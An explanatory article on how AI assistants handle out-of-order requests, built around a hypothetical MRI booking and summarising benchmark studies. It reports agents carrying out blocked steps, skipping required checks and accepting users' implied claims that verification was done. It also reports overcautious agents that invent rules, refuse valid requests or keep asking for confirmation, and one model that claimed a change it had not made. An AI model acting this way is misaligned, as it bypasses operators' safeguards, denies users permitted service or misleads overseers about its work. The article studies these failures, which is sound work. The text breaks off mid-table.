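# Out-of-order requests to AI assistants, and why over-helpful models skip required steps

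## Multi-step tasks, prerequisites and task state

Conversational assistants built on language models now handle bookings, refunds, purchases and other tasks whose steps must happen in a certain order. Users often make out-of-order requests, asking for a later step before a required earlier one is finished or talking as if it were already finished. The models often go along with these requests and skip the required steps. One explanation is that developers train the models to be helpful, and this training has made them too ready to give people whatever they ask for.

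In a hypothetical example, a clinic uses an AI assistant to book MRI scans. Before the assistant may book a slot, a doctor's referral must be on file and the patient must have completed a safety screening for metal implants, some of which the scanner's magnet can move or heat. A patient who has a referral but has not done the screening writes, "Book me in for Thursday." The assistant books a free slot that day and sends a friendly confirmation. The patient is satisfied, but the booking breaks the clinic's rules, and nobody has asked her whether she has a pacemaker.

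### Steps, prerequisites and eligibility

A *workflow* is the set of steps a task requires, with the rules on their order. A *step* is a piece of the work that someone can carry out and that then counts as finished, such as the screening or the booking. A *prerequisite* is a step that must be finished before anyone may carry out another. *Task state* is the record of which steps are done, open, blocked or cancelled at a given moment. When the patient writes, the clinic's looks like this (with one later step added):

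| Step | Requires | Status | May the assistant do it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the referral on file | nothing | done | no, it is already done |
| Complete the safety screening | nothing | open | yes |
| Book a slot | referral and screening | blocked | no |
| Send preparation instructions | booked slot | blocked | no |

The last column follows from a single rule. An assistant may carry out a step if all its prerequisites are done, nobody has cancelled it, and it has not already been done (unless the user has ordered a repeat). The patient asked for a blocked step, but people also ask for steps that are already finished or cancelled, and the rule covers those requests too.

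A workflow usually fixes the order of steps less strictly than a numbered list does. The table doesn't specify whether the referral or the screening comes first, so an assistant that insisted on one order would be inventing a rule. The order also restricts actions more than information. If a user says "Thursday" before the booking is open, the assistant can keep that answer until it is.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) formalises the same ideas by writing task state as G = (V, E, σ, α). V is the set of steps, and E is the set of pairs (u, v) in which step v requires step u. σ gives each step its status, and α holds the finished steps that the user has explicitly authorised the agent to repeat for the current request. A series of checks determines the status. A step is cancelled if someone cancelled it, done if a verified execution of it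 exists, blocked if one of its prerequisites is not done, and otherwise open.

In the test that Zhang and colleagues built, a step counts as "done" only once there is a receipt, which is a line containing the step's own code and the work-order number of the current request. The clinic's equivalent would be a completed questionnaire in the patient's record. A remark in the chat that the screening is done would not count.

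Zhang and colleagues also allow for task state to change when a user cancels a step midway, replaces another step's prerequisites, or drops a single requirement. Suppose the doctor decides that the scan needs a contrast agent, and the clinic requires a blood test first. The booking now has three prerequisites. An assistant that worked out the correct order at the start of the conversation and never rechecked it would get the order wrong.

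### When the program held the order

Older dialogue systems set the order of steps in program code. VoiceXML 2.0, a language for automated telephone services from the web standards body W3C, is a clear example. A developer writes a form made of fields, each with a guard condition. The interpreter repeatedly selects the first eligible field, prompts the caller for it and stores the answer. By default, a field is eligible while it is empty, so a simple form collects one item at a time, from top to bottom. A developer can also write a guard that opens a field only after two others have values, which is what the MRI booking needs. A caller who answered a screening question with "Thursday" would most likely have heard that the system did not understand.

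A dialogue manager built as a state machine maps the points a conversation can reach and the permitted moves between them. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Emora STDM*, complain that these maps tend to have few connections and are too rigid for complex exchanges.

A system can enforce a fixed order of steps without making the conversation rigid, though. *RavenClaw* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2003) described a system at Carnegie Mellon University that treated the two separately. Developers laid out the task as a tree of small units, each with its own preconditions and completion criterion. The user could turn the conversation to another part of the task at any point, as long as this broke none of the constraints in the tree. In the paper's room-booking example, the system asks whether the caller is a registered user, and he replies, "Yes, this is John Doe." The next unit would have asked for his name,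 but its completion criterion is already met, so the engine never schedules it. Skipping this step is harmless because the system already has the answer, whereas the MRI assistant skipped a requirement that nobody had met.

*Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes the design that commercial systems settled on and proposes a replacement. In the existing design, a classifier assigns each message to one of a fixed list of intents and extracts the useful details. "I need a taxi to the station" becomes the intent to book a taxi, with the station as the destination. A dialogue manager then prompts the user for whatever is missing, such as the time and the pick-up point, and stores the answers in variables called slots. This design reliably keeps the steps in order, but it interprets messages poorly because the classifier assigns a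 message to the same intent whatever came before it.

Bocklisch and colleagues work at Rasa, a company that sells software for building assistants, and their replacement gives the language model the understanding and nothing else. The developer writes a *flow*, a list of the steps that one task needs. An MRI flow in Rasa's format could look like this:

```
book_mri:
  description: book an MRI scan
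  steps:
    - call: check_referral
    - call: safety_screening
    - collect: day
    - action: reserve_slot
```

A real one would also need branches for a missing referral and for a patient whose implants rule the scan out. When a message comes in, the model translates it into a few commands. "Book me in for Thursday" would become one command to start the flow and another to set the day to Thursday. The program then runs the steps as written. The day is already set, so the program skips that question, but it still has to go through the referral and screening steps before it reaches the reservation. The model's commands can start flows and fill slots, but they cannot directly remove or alter flows already under way.

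A flow covers only what Bocklisch and colleagues call the "happy path", a conversation in which the user supplies each piece of information when the assistant asks for it. Real users often depart from this path. *Conversation repair*, a set of ready-made routines that apply to every flow, handles these departures. Rasa lists routines for corrections, cancellations, interruptions, skipped questions, requests to repeat something and many other cases. The program keeps its flows in a stack, so if the patient interrupts the screening to ask about parking, the parking question goes on top, and the screening resumes after the answer.

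Bocklisch and colleagues tested the design on 71 scripted conversations with an assistant for a travel-rewards bank account. It passed 95.8% of them, compared with 47.9% for a version built on intents. The company wrote the tests, and its developers used them as a guide while building both versions, which is reason for some caution about the margin. The margin also reflects how well each version handled users who strayed from the task, so it is weak evidence of whether either would have allowed a required step to be skipped.

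An order enforced in code can also be bypassed. A developer can put a guard on a flow so that it cannot start until certain slots have the right values. Rasa's *Starting Flows* gives the example of a billing flow that opens only for a user with a verified identity and email address. The guard has no effect, however, if another flow links to the guarded one or calls it, or if a message that triggers a specific intent forces it to start. A less obvious weakness is that the model fills slots from what the user writes. If "screening complete" were a slot that the model could fill, the patient would only have to say that she had done the screening, and the program would book her appointment even if she had not.

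### When the order is text in a prompt

Many assistants built on language models have no flow. Instead, the developer writes the procedure in ordinary prose in the *system prompt*, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the model receives again at every turn. The user normally doesn't see it. The clinic's system prompt might be several pages long, and one sentence somewhere in it would be an instruction not to book a slot before the screening is complete.

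The model acts through *tool calls*. It writes the name of a function and the details the function needs, such as the patient's number and the date for a booking function, and the surrounding software runs the function and returns the result. An assistant that can do this is an *agent*. The booking function will reserve whatever slot the call specifies, regardless of the screening, unless a developer has built a check into the function or in front of it.

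Researchers test agents in much the same arrangement. *τ-bench* (2024) gives an agent a set of tools, a written policy document and a simulated customer, played by a language model, who might want to change a flight. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), has a system prompt of only a few lines, with the policy pasted in below them. In each turn the agent may send a message or make a tool call, but not both. The next instruction is "Try to be helpful and always follow the policy." Taken literally, this means the policy takes priority, since "always" is stronger than "try". But the MRI patient's request brings the two halves of that sentence into conflict, and the model has to resolve it alone.

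To reply to her correctly, the model now has to find the relevant rule among all the others, work out from the conversation and any earlier tool results that the screening is still incomplete, apply the rule to the booking, and hold off on making it. It has to do this again at every turn, whereas a program can do the same job with one comparison.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Then Page*, say the dominant practice for agents that follow standard operating procedures is to put the whole procedure in the prompt. On the banking tasks they studied, this meant about 10,000 characters of rules at every turn, competing with the conversation for the model's attention. They report that agents skipped checks, acted too early and wrongly refused requests as a result. They attribute part of the problem to prose, which blurs the structure of a procedure, such as the distinction between what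 must be true and how to verify it. When they rewrote the same rules in a form close to program code, with instructions for each check, and left them in the prompt as text, DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from passing 70.4% of 125 banking tasks to passing 86.4%. Two of the other five models did not improve at all.

Zhang and colleagues ran a stricter test. Their agents worked through simulated ten-step projects over 44 turns, using only the instructions and the conversation, and a single wrong, missing or repeated step failed the whole project. The open model Qwen3-235B succeeded in 38% of 128 projects, and in 80% when it could reason before each turn. Even with reasoning, it made at least one error in one project in five, although the instructions stated the rules outright.

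Skipping a required step can look like good service to the customer. *Beyond IVR* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for customer-support agents, describes a case where going straight to approval meets the user's goal but breaks the business's own rules.

Developers put up with this because text is so flexible. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) contrasts a hard-coded program, which runs exactly what its author wrote, with an agent that directs itself, which can do anything but offers no guarantees. The paper proposes leaving the order of work to the program and calling on the model only for the steps that need judgement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws a similar line between systems that follow predefined code paths and systems in which the model directs its own process. (It calls the first kind "workflows", a narrower use of the word than the one here.) Developers don't have to choose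 one approach for a whole assistant. Rasa now lets them mix fixed and model-directed steps within one flow, and recommends fixed steps for critical business rules. Other software lets the agent choose a step but blocks it if it is the wrong one.

Where the procedure is only text, the model's own habits matter much more. Many of them come from *training on human preferences*. Usually, people compare several answers to the same message and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people will like, and the developers then adjust the assistant's model until its answers score higher. Much of a model's ability to respond usefully to requests, rather than just continue text, comes from this training. The training also makes the model's behaviour depend on what the people comparing answers could see. Someone shown only the patient's message and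 a quick, friendly confirmation for Thursday could not know that a screening was missing.

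## Requests that come too early, and what a good reply does

An *out-of-order request* asks for a step that is blocked, finished or cancelled in the current task state. "Book me in for Thursday" asks for a blocked step, because the patient has not done the safety screening. If she asked the clinic to put her referral on file, where it already is, she would be asking for a finished step. If she cancelled the scan on Monday and asked for the preparation instructions on Tuesday, she would be asking for a cancelled step.

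A request for a blocked step is a *premature request*. If the assistant carries out the step anyway, that is *premature execution*. The patient has done nothing wrong by asking, because she cannot see the clinic's workflow. The assistant is responsible for following it.

Requests for finished steps are usually easy to handle. If the patient asks for a referral that is already on file, the assistant tells her so and leaves it alone. Occasionally a finished step needs redoing. Suppose she completed the screening last week and now writes that she forgot to mention a cochlear implant. Her old answers are wrong, so the assistant should reopen the screening, which blocks the booking until she has finished. If she asks for a step she cancelled, the assistant should check what she wants, since she may have changed her mind or forgotten that she cancelled it.

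Assistants do much worse in tests when users stray from the expected order. In *FlowAgent*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2025) sorted these departures into *procedure jumping* (skipping steps or going back to earlier ones), changes of intent, including cancellations, and replies that avoid the question. A language model played the customer in six in-house workflows. GPT-4o, with the workflow in its prompt as plain text, met the customer's main goals in 62.5% of conversations without departures but only 18.0% of those with them. Their own system, FlowAgent, which rejects tool calls whose preconditions are unmet, fell from 67.7% to 32.0%. GPT-4o is now an old model. The results also combine all the departures, so they cannot show how much of the drop came from requests for blocked steps.

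### When the order matters

Doing a step early is only an error if there was a reason for the order. A *hard prerequisite* comes from safety, the law, or a later step's need for data that only an earlier one can produce. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a data prerequisite, in which an agent has to refund a customer and then send a notification containing the refund's reference number. The number doesn't exist until the refund has gone through, so reversing the steps wouldn't make sense.

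An *operator's rule* is an order of steps chosen by the operator, the organisation that deploys the assistant. *PolicyGuide* (2026) lists several such rules from the telecom policy in τ²-Bench. The assistant may send a payment request only for a bill it has confirmed as overdue, may take the payment only after the customer accepts the request, and must then check that the bill shows as paid. A different phone company might choose another order, such as taking the payment first and correcting mistakes later.

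The MRI booking involves both kinds of prerequisite. Screening is a hard prerequisite for the scan because the magnet endangers the patient once she is near the scanner. It has to come before the booking only because the clinic requires it, presumably to avoid giving slots to people it will have to turn away. A clinic that screened patients on the morning of the appointment would not be reckless. Booking before screening is still an error at this clinic, because an assistant has no authority to drop its operator's rules, but it is much less dangerous than scanning before screening.

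The order of steps is often only a custom. A receptionist usually asks for a phone number before asking which day suits, but nothing goes wrong if the answers arrive the other way round. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that do office work, makes a useful distinction between stages that only organise an agent's own work and approvals that are required. An agent writing a report might research it in one stage and add citations in another, but any other arrangement would do if the report were equally well sourced. A required approval is different, because even a correct forecast cannot take effect without it.

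It is often hard to tell from a written procedure which steps are in a particular order only by custom. Specialists in business processes have long distinguished two ways to read a procedure: as a "closed" model, which forbids anything it doesn't specify, or as an "open" model, which allows anything its constraints don't rule out (*Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models*, 2015). A numbered list encourages the closed reading even when its author meant only to describe a typical case.

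A field study of cancer wards in Danish hospitals, which Hildebrandt and Mukkamala (2011) use in *Declarative Event-Based Workflow as Distributed Dynamic Condition Response Graphs*, illustrates this problem. A doctor must sign after prescribing medicine and must not sign an empty record. Writing this as "prescribe, then sign" accidentally bans a doctor from adding two prescriptions and signing once, which the rules allow. But nobody should relax the rule that a nurse may not give the medicine until a doctor has signed for it.

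### Five ways to reply

The assistant has to check the task state before choosing a reply. If it turns the patient away without opening her record, it may be refusing someone who did the screening on paper last week. Lin and colleagues call the proper alternative *investigated non-action*, in which the agent completes the relevant checks, finds that the step should not go ahead, and stops.

One study tested five models on 570 simulated tasks, each model in two software set-ups, and found that agents often stopped or acted before completing the required checks. In tasks where the agent should have ended up doing nothing, it stopped too early in 22% to 63% of runs, depending on the model and set-up. In tasks that called for a single action, the agent acted too early in 37% to 67% of the runs in which it acted at all. Claude Opus 5 stopped too early in 35% to 37% of runs and acted too early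 in 39% to 43%, while GPT-5.6 Sol stopped too early in 30% to 35% and acted too early in 46% to 50%. The scoring requirements were hidden from the agents, so they may have missed some checks because they did not know they had to make them. Agents that had completed the checks nearly always carried out the action correctly.

**Declining and naming the missing step** is right when the assistant cannot do that step itself. If the patient had no referral, it could write, "I can't book the scan yet because we don't have a referral from your doctor. Once it arrives, I can look for a slot on Thursday." She would then know what to do next, which she wouldn't learn from a bare refusal. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to refuse explicitly or ask for clarification. An agent fails if it silently stops halfway or if it carries out the action while expressing doubts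 about it. The reply "You're booked for Thursday, but please remember that you still need a safety screening" would therefore fail.

In the original example, the best reply is to do the missing step first. If the clinic lets the assistant ask the screening questions, the assistant can write, "Before I can book Thursday, I need to ask you some safety questions. Do you have a pacemaker or any other implant?" The patient may well have her appointment booked five minutes later.

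Asking a question makes sense when the assistant can't tell what the patient wants, or when the records don't show clearly which steps are done. For example, she might have one referral for her knee and another for her back. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a check that customer-service agents run before an irreversible action. The check has four possible outcomes: the agent goes ahead as planned, corrects the action or its place in the sequence, asks the customer, or blocks the action because the firm's records contradict it. Asking is right only if the conversation so far can't settle the matter, so a patient who has already said she wants Thursday shouldn't have to repeat it.

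When the missing step takes a while, the assistant can note the request and return to it later. For example, the patient may have an implant and need to ask her surgeon which model it is. The assistant can record that she wants Thursday and resume the booking when she replies, as long as it tells her the slot isn't reserved. It also needs a way to return to the request, because a note that nobody reads has the same effect as a refusal. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) gives a good example from an online bank. When work needs approval, the agent records the case, creates an approval request with the approver and an expiry date, marks the request as pending, and stops there.

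If the order is only custom, the assistant should **comply** with the patient's request. Suppose the booking form lists the phone number before the day, and she gives the day first. The assistant shouldn't insist on the phone number first, because that order is only the form's layout.

An assistant can easily combine these replies in one message. If a user says "Book me in for Thursday", a good assistant might note the day, say that the slot is not yet reserved, and start on the screening questions.

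### Borderline cases

Suppose the patient asks what an MRI scan involves before doing the screening. The assistant should answer, even though the scan is several steps away, because answering a question about a step is not the same as executing it. The hospital-booking workflow in Shi and colleagues' paper has a routine with no preconditions for handling questions outside the procedure.

*HINTBench* (2026) describes the opposite confusion. A user asks an agent only to check whether a transfer of 5,000 yuan is possible and what the fee would be, but the agent makes the transfer. Similarly, if the patient asks, "Could I have the scan on Thursday?", she may only want to know whether a slot is free. The screening doesn't affect whether a slot is free, and she hasn't asked for a booking yet.

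Some questions do depend on an earlier step, because the answer doesn't exist until someone has done it. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who says, "Just tell me the result of the appointment," when the agent has not yet made the booking. The user is asking only for information, but the agent would have to make it up. The MRI patient would be in the same position if she asked whether her implant was safe to scan. The assistant could explain why some implants are a problem, but it could not tell her whether hers was safe.

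A *provisional hold* is a harder case. The patient writes, "Fine, I'll do the questions tonight, but can you keep Thursday for me?" Whether the assistant may agree depends on the clinic's system. If the clinic offers a hold that lapses after a day unless the screening is complete, the assistant may place it, because the hold is a separate step with its own prerequisites. But if the assistant can only book a slot, doing so and calling it provisional would be premature execution. Other patients would lose the slot, and nothing would release it if she never answered the questions.

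The doctor may also have waived the screening, perhaps because the hospital did an equivalent one yesterday. In Hildebrandt and Mukkamala's notation, the task state records which events have happened, which must still happen, and which currently belong to the process. An event that drops out of the process stops blocking whatever depended on it, so a valid waiver would remove the screening and the booking would need only the referral. The clinic still has to decide who may grant a waiver. In *Case Handling*, Van der Aalst, Weske and Grünbauer proposed an approach to flexible office work that separates permission to skip a task from permission to carry it out. A radiologist might be able to waive the screening, while the assistant could only administer it. If the assistant hears of a waiver only from the patient, it needs to find the waiver in her record before relying on it.

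Finally, the patient may ask for step three when the assistant could do steps one and two itself. If those steps are checks, her request generally gives it permission to do them. Someone who asks for a booking has little reason to object to the assistant looking up whether she has a referral. *SOPBench* (2025), which tests agents on standard operating procedures, requires an agent to run the necessary verification steps before the action the user asked for, along with any prerequisites those steps have.

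The request less clearly covers steps that have consequences of their own. If the referral were missing, the assistant might be able to request one from her doctor, but it should ask her first, because doing so would share her plans with another person and perhaps cost her money. Only the patient can answer the screening questions, so an assistant that filled in the questionnaire from her old records would mark the step as complete without screening her.

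Sometimes the user's wording puts the steps in a bad order. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a traveller tells an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Models in their tests cancelled the flight before checking for a suitable seat. There was none, so the traveller was left without a flight. The traveller wanted to change flights, and checking for seats first would have served that purpose without contradicting the request.

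### How a sequence goes wrong

*PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) sorts the failures of 35 business assistants into four classes. The assistants ran on the platform of Yellow.ai, where both authors work, and handled tasks such as subscriptions, billing disputes and account support. The percentages below come from tests of the assistants' original prompts, before the company's software repaired them. The MRI versions are hypothetical.

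| Failure class | What the assistant does | MRI version | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call skip | omits a required tool call | checks the referral, never opens the screening record, books | 34% |
| Step collapsing | goes to the last step without the intermediate ones | books at once, with neither check | 28% |
| Rule violation | ignores an explicit constraint in the prompt | reads internal notes aloud to the patient | 22% |
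| Step reordering | does the steps in the wrong sequence | books Thursday, then sends the screening questions | 16% |

Skipped calls, collapsed steps and reordered steps together make up 78% of the failures. A premature request encourages the assistant to collapse the steps, because the user names only the last one. Chaitanya and Gundakaram give the example of an assistant that transfers a customer to a human agent without trying the self-service steps.

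The percentages are rough, however. They show how the failures divide up, but the paper gives no raw counts, so readers can't work out how often an assistant skips a step. A language model judged which tests failed. The classes also overlap. In the original MRI example, the referral is on file and only the screening is missing, so the assistant's booking is both a skipped call and a collapse. Chaitanya and Gundakaram conclude that the models are capable enough and that the prompts cause the failures. That conclusion benefits a company whose software repairs prompts, though it may still be true.

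*DialFork* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026) produced the same failures on purpose. It took simulated conversations that followed a procedure and, partway through, instructed the assistant to depart from it. One group of instructions left the goal and the available steps unchanged and corrupted only the choice of the next step, so that the assistant skipped steps, reversed their order or repeated them. (PRISM has no class for repetition.) In one example, a user asks to view a flat and gives his name, and the assistant says the viewing is booked before he has said which flat he means. The other groups cover an assistant that follows the wrong workflow, one that pursues a different goal, and one with an extra goal that keeps interfering. The experiment cannot show how common these failures are, but it separates a bad choice of step from other reasons an assistant might depart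 from the procedure.

### Rules that nobody made

Models can also be too strict about order. In *Turning Conversations into Workflows*, Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave language models records of customer-service conversations and had the models write down the workflow the agents had followed. A simulated agent then used each workflow to serve simulated customers, and the researchers reviewed the errors by hand.

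One of the original rules allowed a return if the customer had bought the item within 90 days, had the receipt, or had the original packaging. The models tended to turn these alternatives into a sequence, in which the agent asked about the date first, then about the receipt if the purchase was too old, and so on. Customers still got the right result, but the conversations took longer.

Other distortions did more damage. Where a workflow let the agent ask for either a full name or an account ID, the models often kept only one option, and a simulated customer who had only a name got stuck when asked for an account ID. Similarly, an assistant at the MRI clinic might insist on an online questionnaire when a phone call with a nurse would also be acceptable. Where the agent was supposed to ask for the customer's membership level only if there was no system error, the models often made it ask every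 customer.

The models also merged steps, for instance by asking for an account ID, an email address, an order number and a username all at once. This is harmless because the model still collects every answer, unlike collapsing in PRISM's taxonomy, which leaves some out.

Some of the trouble came from the conversations, in which human agents had reordered, skipped and merged steps. The best workflows drawn from these records handled about 61% of scenarios correctly on average, compared with about 92% for the best workflows drawn from artificial conversations that kept strictly to the rules. The study is only indirect evidence of how a current assistant would treat a flexible rule in its prompt, because the models date from 2024 and early 2025 and were writing procedures down rather than serving customers.

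Agents that serve customers can also be too strict. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* describes agents that ask for confirmation again after the customer has already approved the action, and adds a prompt that encourages them to proceed. If a developer made the MRI assistant more cautious, it might repeatedly ask the patient to confirm Thursday.

Liu and colleagues designed their test to catch both faults. It has 263 pairs of tasks, and the tasks in each pair differ by a single detail that makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Probably few of the pairs test only the order of steps, since the details also include missing information, conflicting evidence and broken tools. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs,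 and 13 scored below 50%.

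## Requests that imply an earlier step is finished

Sometimes a user asks for a step too early and writes as though the earlier step were finished. "Now that the screening is out of the way, book Thursday" requests the same blocked step as "Book Thursday", but it also implies that the screening is done. This is an *implied state transition*, a change of task state implied by the user's wording without any evidence that it happened. If the assistant goes along with it, the patient gets a booking she shouldn't have, and the assistant may never return to the screening because it now appears complete in the conversation.

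The MRI patient could phrase her request in at least four ways:

| What she writes | What she states | What she takes for granted | Evidence about the screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Book Thursday." | nothing | at most, that the clinic can book her now | none |
| "Now that the screening is out of the way, book Thursday." | nothing | that the screening is finished | she seems to think it is |
| "I did the screening yesterday, book Thursday." | that she did it, and when | that it was the right screening and that it counts | her word, with a date to look up |
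| "Your colleague said I can skip the screening." | that a colleague told her so | that the colleague was allowed to waive it | a second-hand report of a waiver |

"Book Thursday" is only a premature request. A patient who had never heard of the screening would write the same thing.

"Now that the screening is out of the way" is the clearest implied transition, and a user who says it before finishing the screening isn't necessarily being dishonest. The user may have closed the questionnaire before the last page, or mistaken a phone call about a referral for the screening. People also describe things as done when they are still under way. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models check whether simulated customers were behaving realistically. They instructed the models to treat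 a customer who mentions "the transfer I just made" while the agent is still working on it as imprecise, not as making something up.

"I did the screening yesterday" is an explicit claim. *Scorekeeping* (2018), a short philosophical article, argues that asserting something both proposes it as shared information and commits the speaker to it. The assistant can therefore reasonably ask her about the screening if the clinic has no record of it. Her message still only implies other things, such as that she submitted the form and that none of her answers ruled out a scan.

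The message about the colleague instead implies that someone has removed the screening from the list of requirements, not that anyone has done it.

The phrasing also affects how easily the assistant can disagree. If a patient says outright that she was screened yesterday, the assistant can answer, "I can't find a screening from yesterday." But if it replies "Sorry, Thursday is full" to the patient whose request only implies that she has been screened, it turns down the booking without correcting her mistake. To correct it, the assistant has to bring up the screening, which she treated as settled.

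### Why listeners let assumptions pass

A *presupposition* is something a speaker takes for granted. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) noticed that people can usually presuppose something new without trouble. For example, "The king of France is bald" requires that France has exactly one king. Under Lewis's rule of *accommodation*, if nobody had assumed that before, the presupposition comes into existence as soon as someone says the sentence, "provided that nobody objects", and the sentence then makes sense. Lewis said the rule holds only other things being equal and within certain limits, which he left unspecified. *Accommodation in a Language Game* (2015), a later chapter on the rule, treats the "other things being equal" condition as one of four questions that need answering.

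Robert Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002) defines common ground as the background information that speakers treat as shared. In the simplest case, this is what they commonly believe, meaning that everyone in the conversation believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. A speaker presupposes something when she believes that it is common belief, and she can be wrong. Suppose the patient says, "Now that the screening is out of the way," to a receptionist who can see an unfinished questionnaire on the screen. The patient believes it is common belief that the screening is done, but it isn't, because the receptionist doesn't believe it. Stalnaker points out that whenever two people's presuppositions differ in this way, at least one of them has a false belief.

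In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob may not have known about the sister, but he now knows that Alice takes it for granted that she has one. People generally know whether they have sisters, so he has no reason to doubt it, and asking for proof would be odd. Accepting an assumption in this way, called accommodation, is polite and keeps conversations short.

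Some facts become common ground without anyone's testimony. Stalnaker describes two Californians in a room when the lights go out. Each sees it happen and sees that the other does too, so the outage immediately becomes common belief, along with obvious consequences such as the clocks having stopped. If the patient answers the screening questions in the chat and the clinic's system returns a confirmation there, the completed screening becomes common ground in much the same way.

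People also look for evidence that they have understood each other well enough for the purpose at hand. *Grounding in Communication* (Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, 1991) calls this *grounding*. A nod is enough for gossip, but someone taking down a phone number will often repeat it back. An assistant can do the same by asking, "So your screening is done and you'd like Thursday?" If the patient says yes, the assistant has confirmed what she meant but has learned almost nothing about whether the screening is done, because her answer repeats the assumption she started with.

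Computer scientists encountered a related problem in the 1980s while building programs that inferred a user's plan from her question. In *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* (1986), Martha Pollack objected that existing models assumed the user and the system agreed about which actions would work, so they couldn't respond sensibly to a plan based on a mistake. In one of her examples, someone who wants to talk to a friend asks for the phone number of a hospital, but the friend has already gone home. The hospital's number would answer the question but wouldn't help the caller reach the friend. A helpful reply says that the friend has been discharged and gives the friend's home number.

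The equivalent reply to the MRI request would be, "Your screening isn't finished yet. There are four questions left, and then I can book Thursday."

### When the assumption is a required check

Lewis compared conversation with baseball, in which a batter may walk to first base after four bad pitches, known as balls. If he walks after three, he has broken the rules, and the umpire doesn't add a fourth ball to make the walk legal. By contrast, Lewis argued, conversations tend to adjust so that whatever people say counts as acceptable. The clinic's task state has to work like the baseball score, so the screening stays incomplete even if someone books a slot or talks as if it were finished.

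An assistant built on a language model uses the same text to track what the user takes for granted and which steps have been done. It should accept many of the user's assumptions, such as that the patient has a sore knee or that "Thursday" means this Thursday. But it should not accept that the screening is finished until it has looked at a record. The grammar doesn't help it spot this assumption, because "now that the screening is out of the way" has the same form as "now that the kids are back at school".

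Lewis's paper also bears on the message about the colleague. He imagines a person who has agreed to be under another's control and do only what the other permits. When the person in control says that something is allowed, his saying so makes it allowed. No one else's words have that effect, so the patient's report of a waiver doesn't waive anything. It only gives the assistant a reason to look for the waiver in her record.

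A clinic also has to decide what makes a step "done". Lewis says a baseball score can be defined as either what the rules imply, given what the players did, or what the official scoreboard shows. Suppose the patient filled in a paper form last week and nobody entered it. Her screening is done under the first definition, and the record is wrong. Under the second, it isn't done yet because someone at the clinic made a mistake. An assistant can usually see only the clinic's record, so it should tell her that it can't find a screening rather than that she hasn't done one, which may be false.

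### Whether a user's word should count

Verifying everything would be absurd. Whether an assistant should take the user's word depends first on who has authority over the fact. Users have authority over what they want and over much of their own lives. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction for models to be wary of users who merely insist or claim expertise, with an exception for facts about a user's own situation that only she could know.

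The MRI screening shows how narrow this authority can be. The clinic relies on the patient's word for many of the answers, because she knows whether she has a pacemaker. But the clinic has to confirm that it has received all the answers and that they allow a scan. If she writes, "I have no implants, so book Thursday," she has answered one question, and the assistant should keep that answer and ask the rest.

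If there is a record, the assistant can check it, and her wording hardly matters. An MIT course handout on Lewis's paper, *Lewis*, raises the question of whether accommodation, which may fill a gap in what people assume, also makes them give up something they already believed. A record that contains no screening leaves a gap. She may have used paper, or the system may be slow to update, so the assistant should ask where and when she did it. A record showing that she stopped at question six contradicts her, and the assistant can tell her so and open question seven. In both cases the booking has to wait, because this clinic requires a completed questionnaire on file.

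Some facts can't be looked up in any record. If a patient has to fast before a procedure, only she knows whether she had breakfast. Asking her is the only possible check, and the operator has to decide whether her answer is enough.

Let p be the chance that such a claim is false, M the loss from acting on a false one, and K the loss from checking. Taking the user's word is better only if p × M is less than K. Suppose that one patient in 50 who says she has done the screening is wrong, and that each wrong booking wastes a 45-minute slot. Taking patients at their word would then waste an average of 0.9 minutes of scanner time per claim, while looking up a record takes a second or two, so checking is worthwhile even though 98% of the patients are right. If a user says she has already given her phone number, the assistant can carry on, because a mistake would do almost no harm.

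Most users are honest, being doubted is unpleasant, and records are sometimes wrong. These are reasons to trust users, but they mainly count against turning people away without checking. If nearly everyone who claims to have done the screening has done it, nearly every lookup will confirm it, and the patient may never notice the check. Trust matters more when checking is slow or intrusive, such as when the clinic would have to phone her surgeon.

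Treating p as fixed is also a problem. If saying a particular sentence unlocks a refund or somebody else's account, dishonest people will learn to use it, and p will rise. This matters less for MRI screening, since few patients gain anything by lying about it. In any case, the calculation is the operator's to make, and a clinic that has written "no booking before screening" has already decided that a patient's word isn't enough.

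### What models do with a false or missing verification

Basta and colleagues tested seven models as customer-support agents for an invented company. A customer wanted to change the email address on an account, which the agent could do only if the company's system reported that the customer had entered a valid code. The first message always included a system note that nobody had attempted verification, that the code was invalid, or that it was valid. Except in control conversations, the customer then pressed for the change by claiming expertise, claiming that other people agreed, citing a source or simply repeating themselves.

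In the conversations with an invalid code, the customer writes, "I've just entered the code," which is true but suggests that the code worked.

The counts below cover all 30 scenarios, with 480 conversations per model for each state of verification:

| Model | Made the change with no verification | Made the change after an invalid code | Refused despite a valid code | Valid code: reported a change it had not made |
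|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 12 | 0 | 242 | 96 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 62 | 15 | 14 | 0 |

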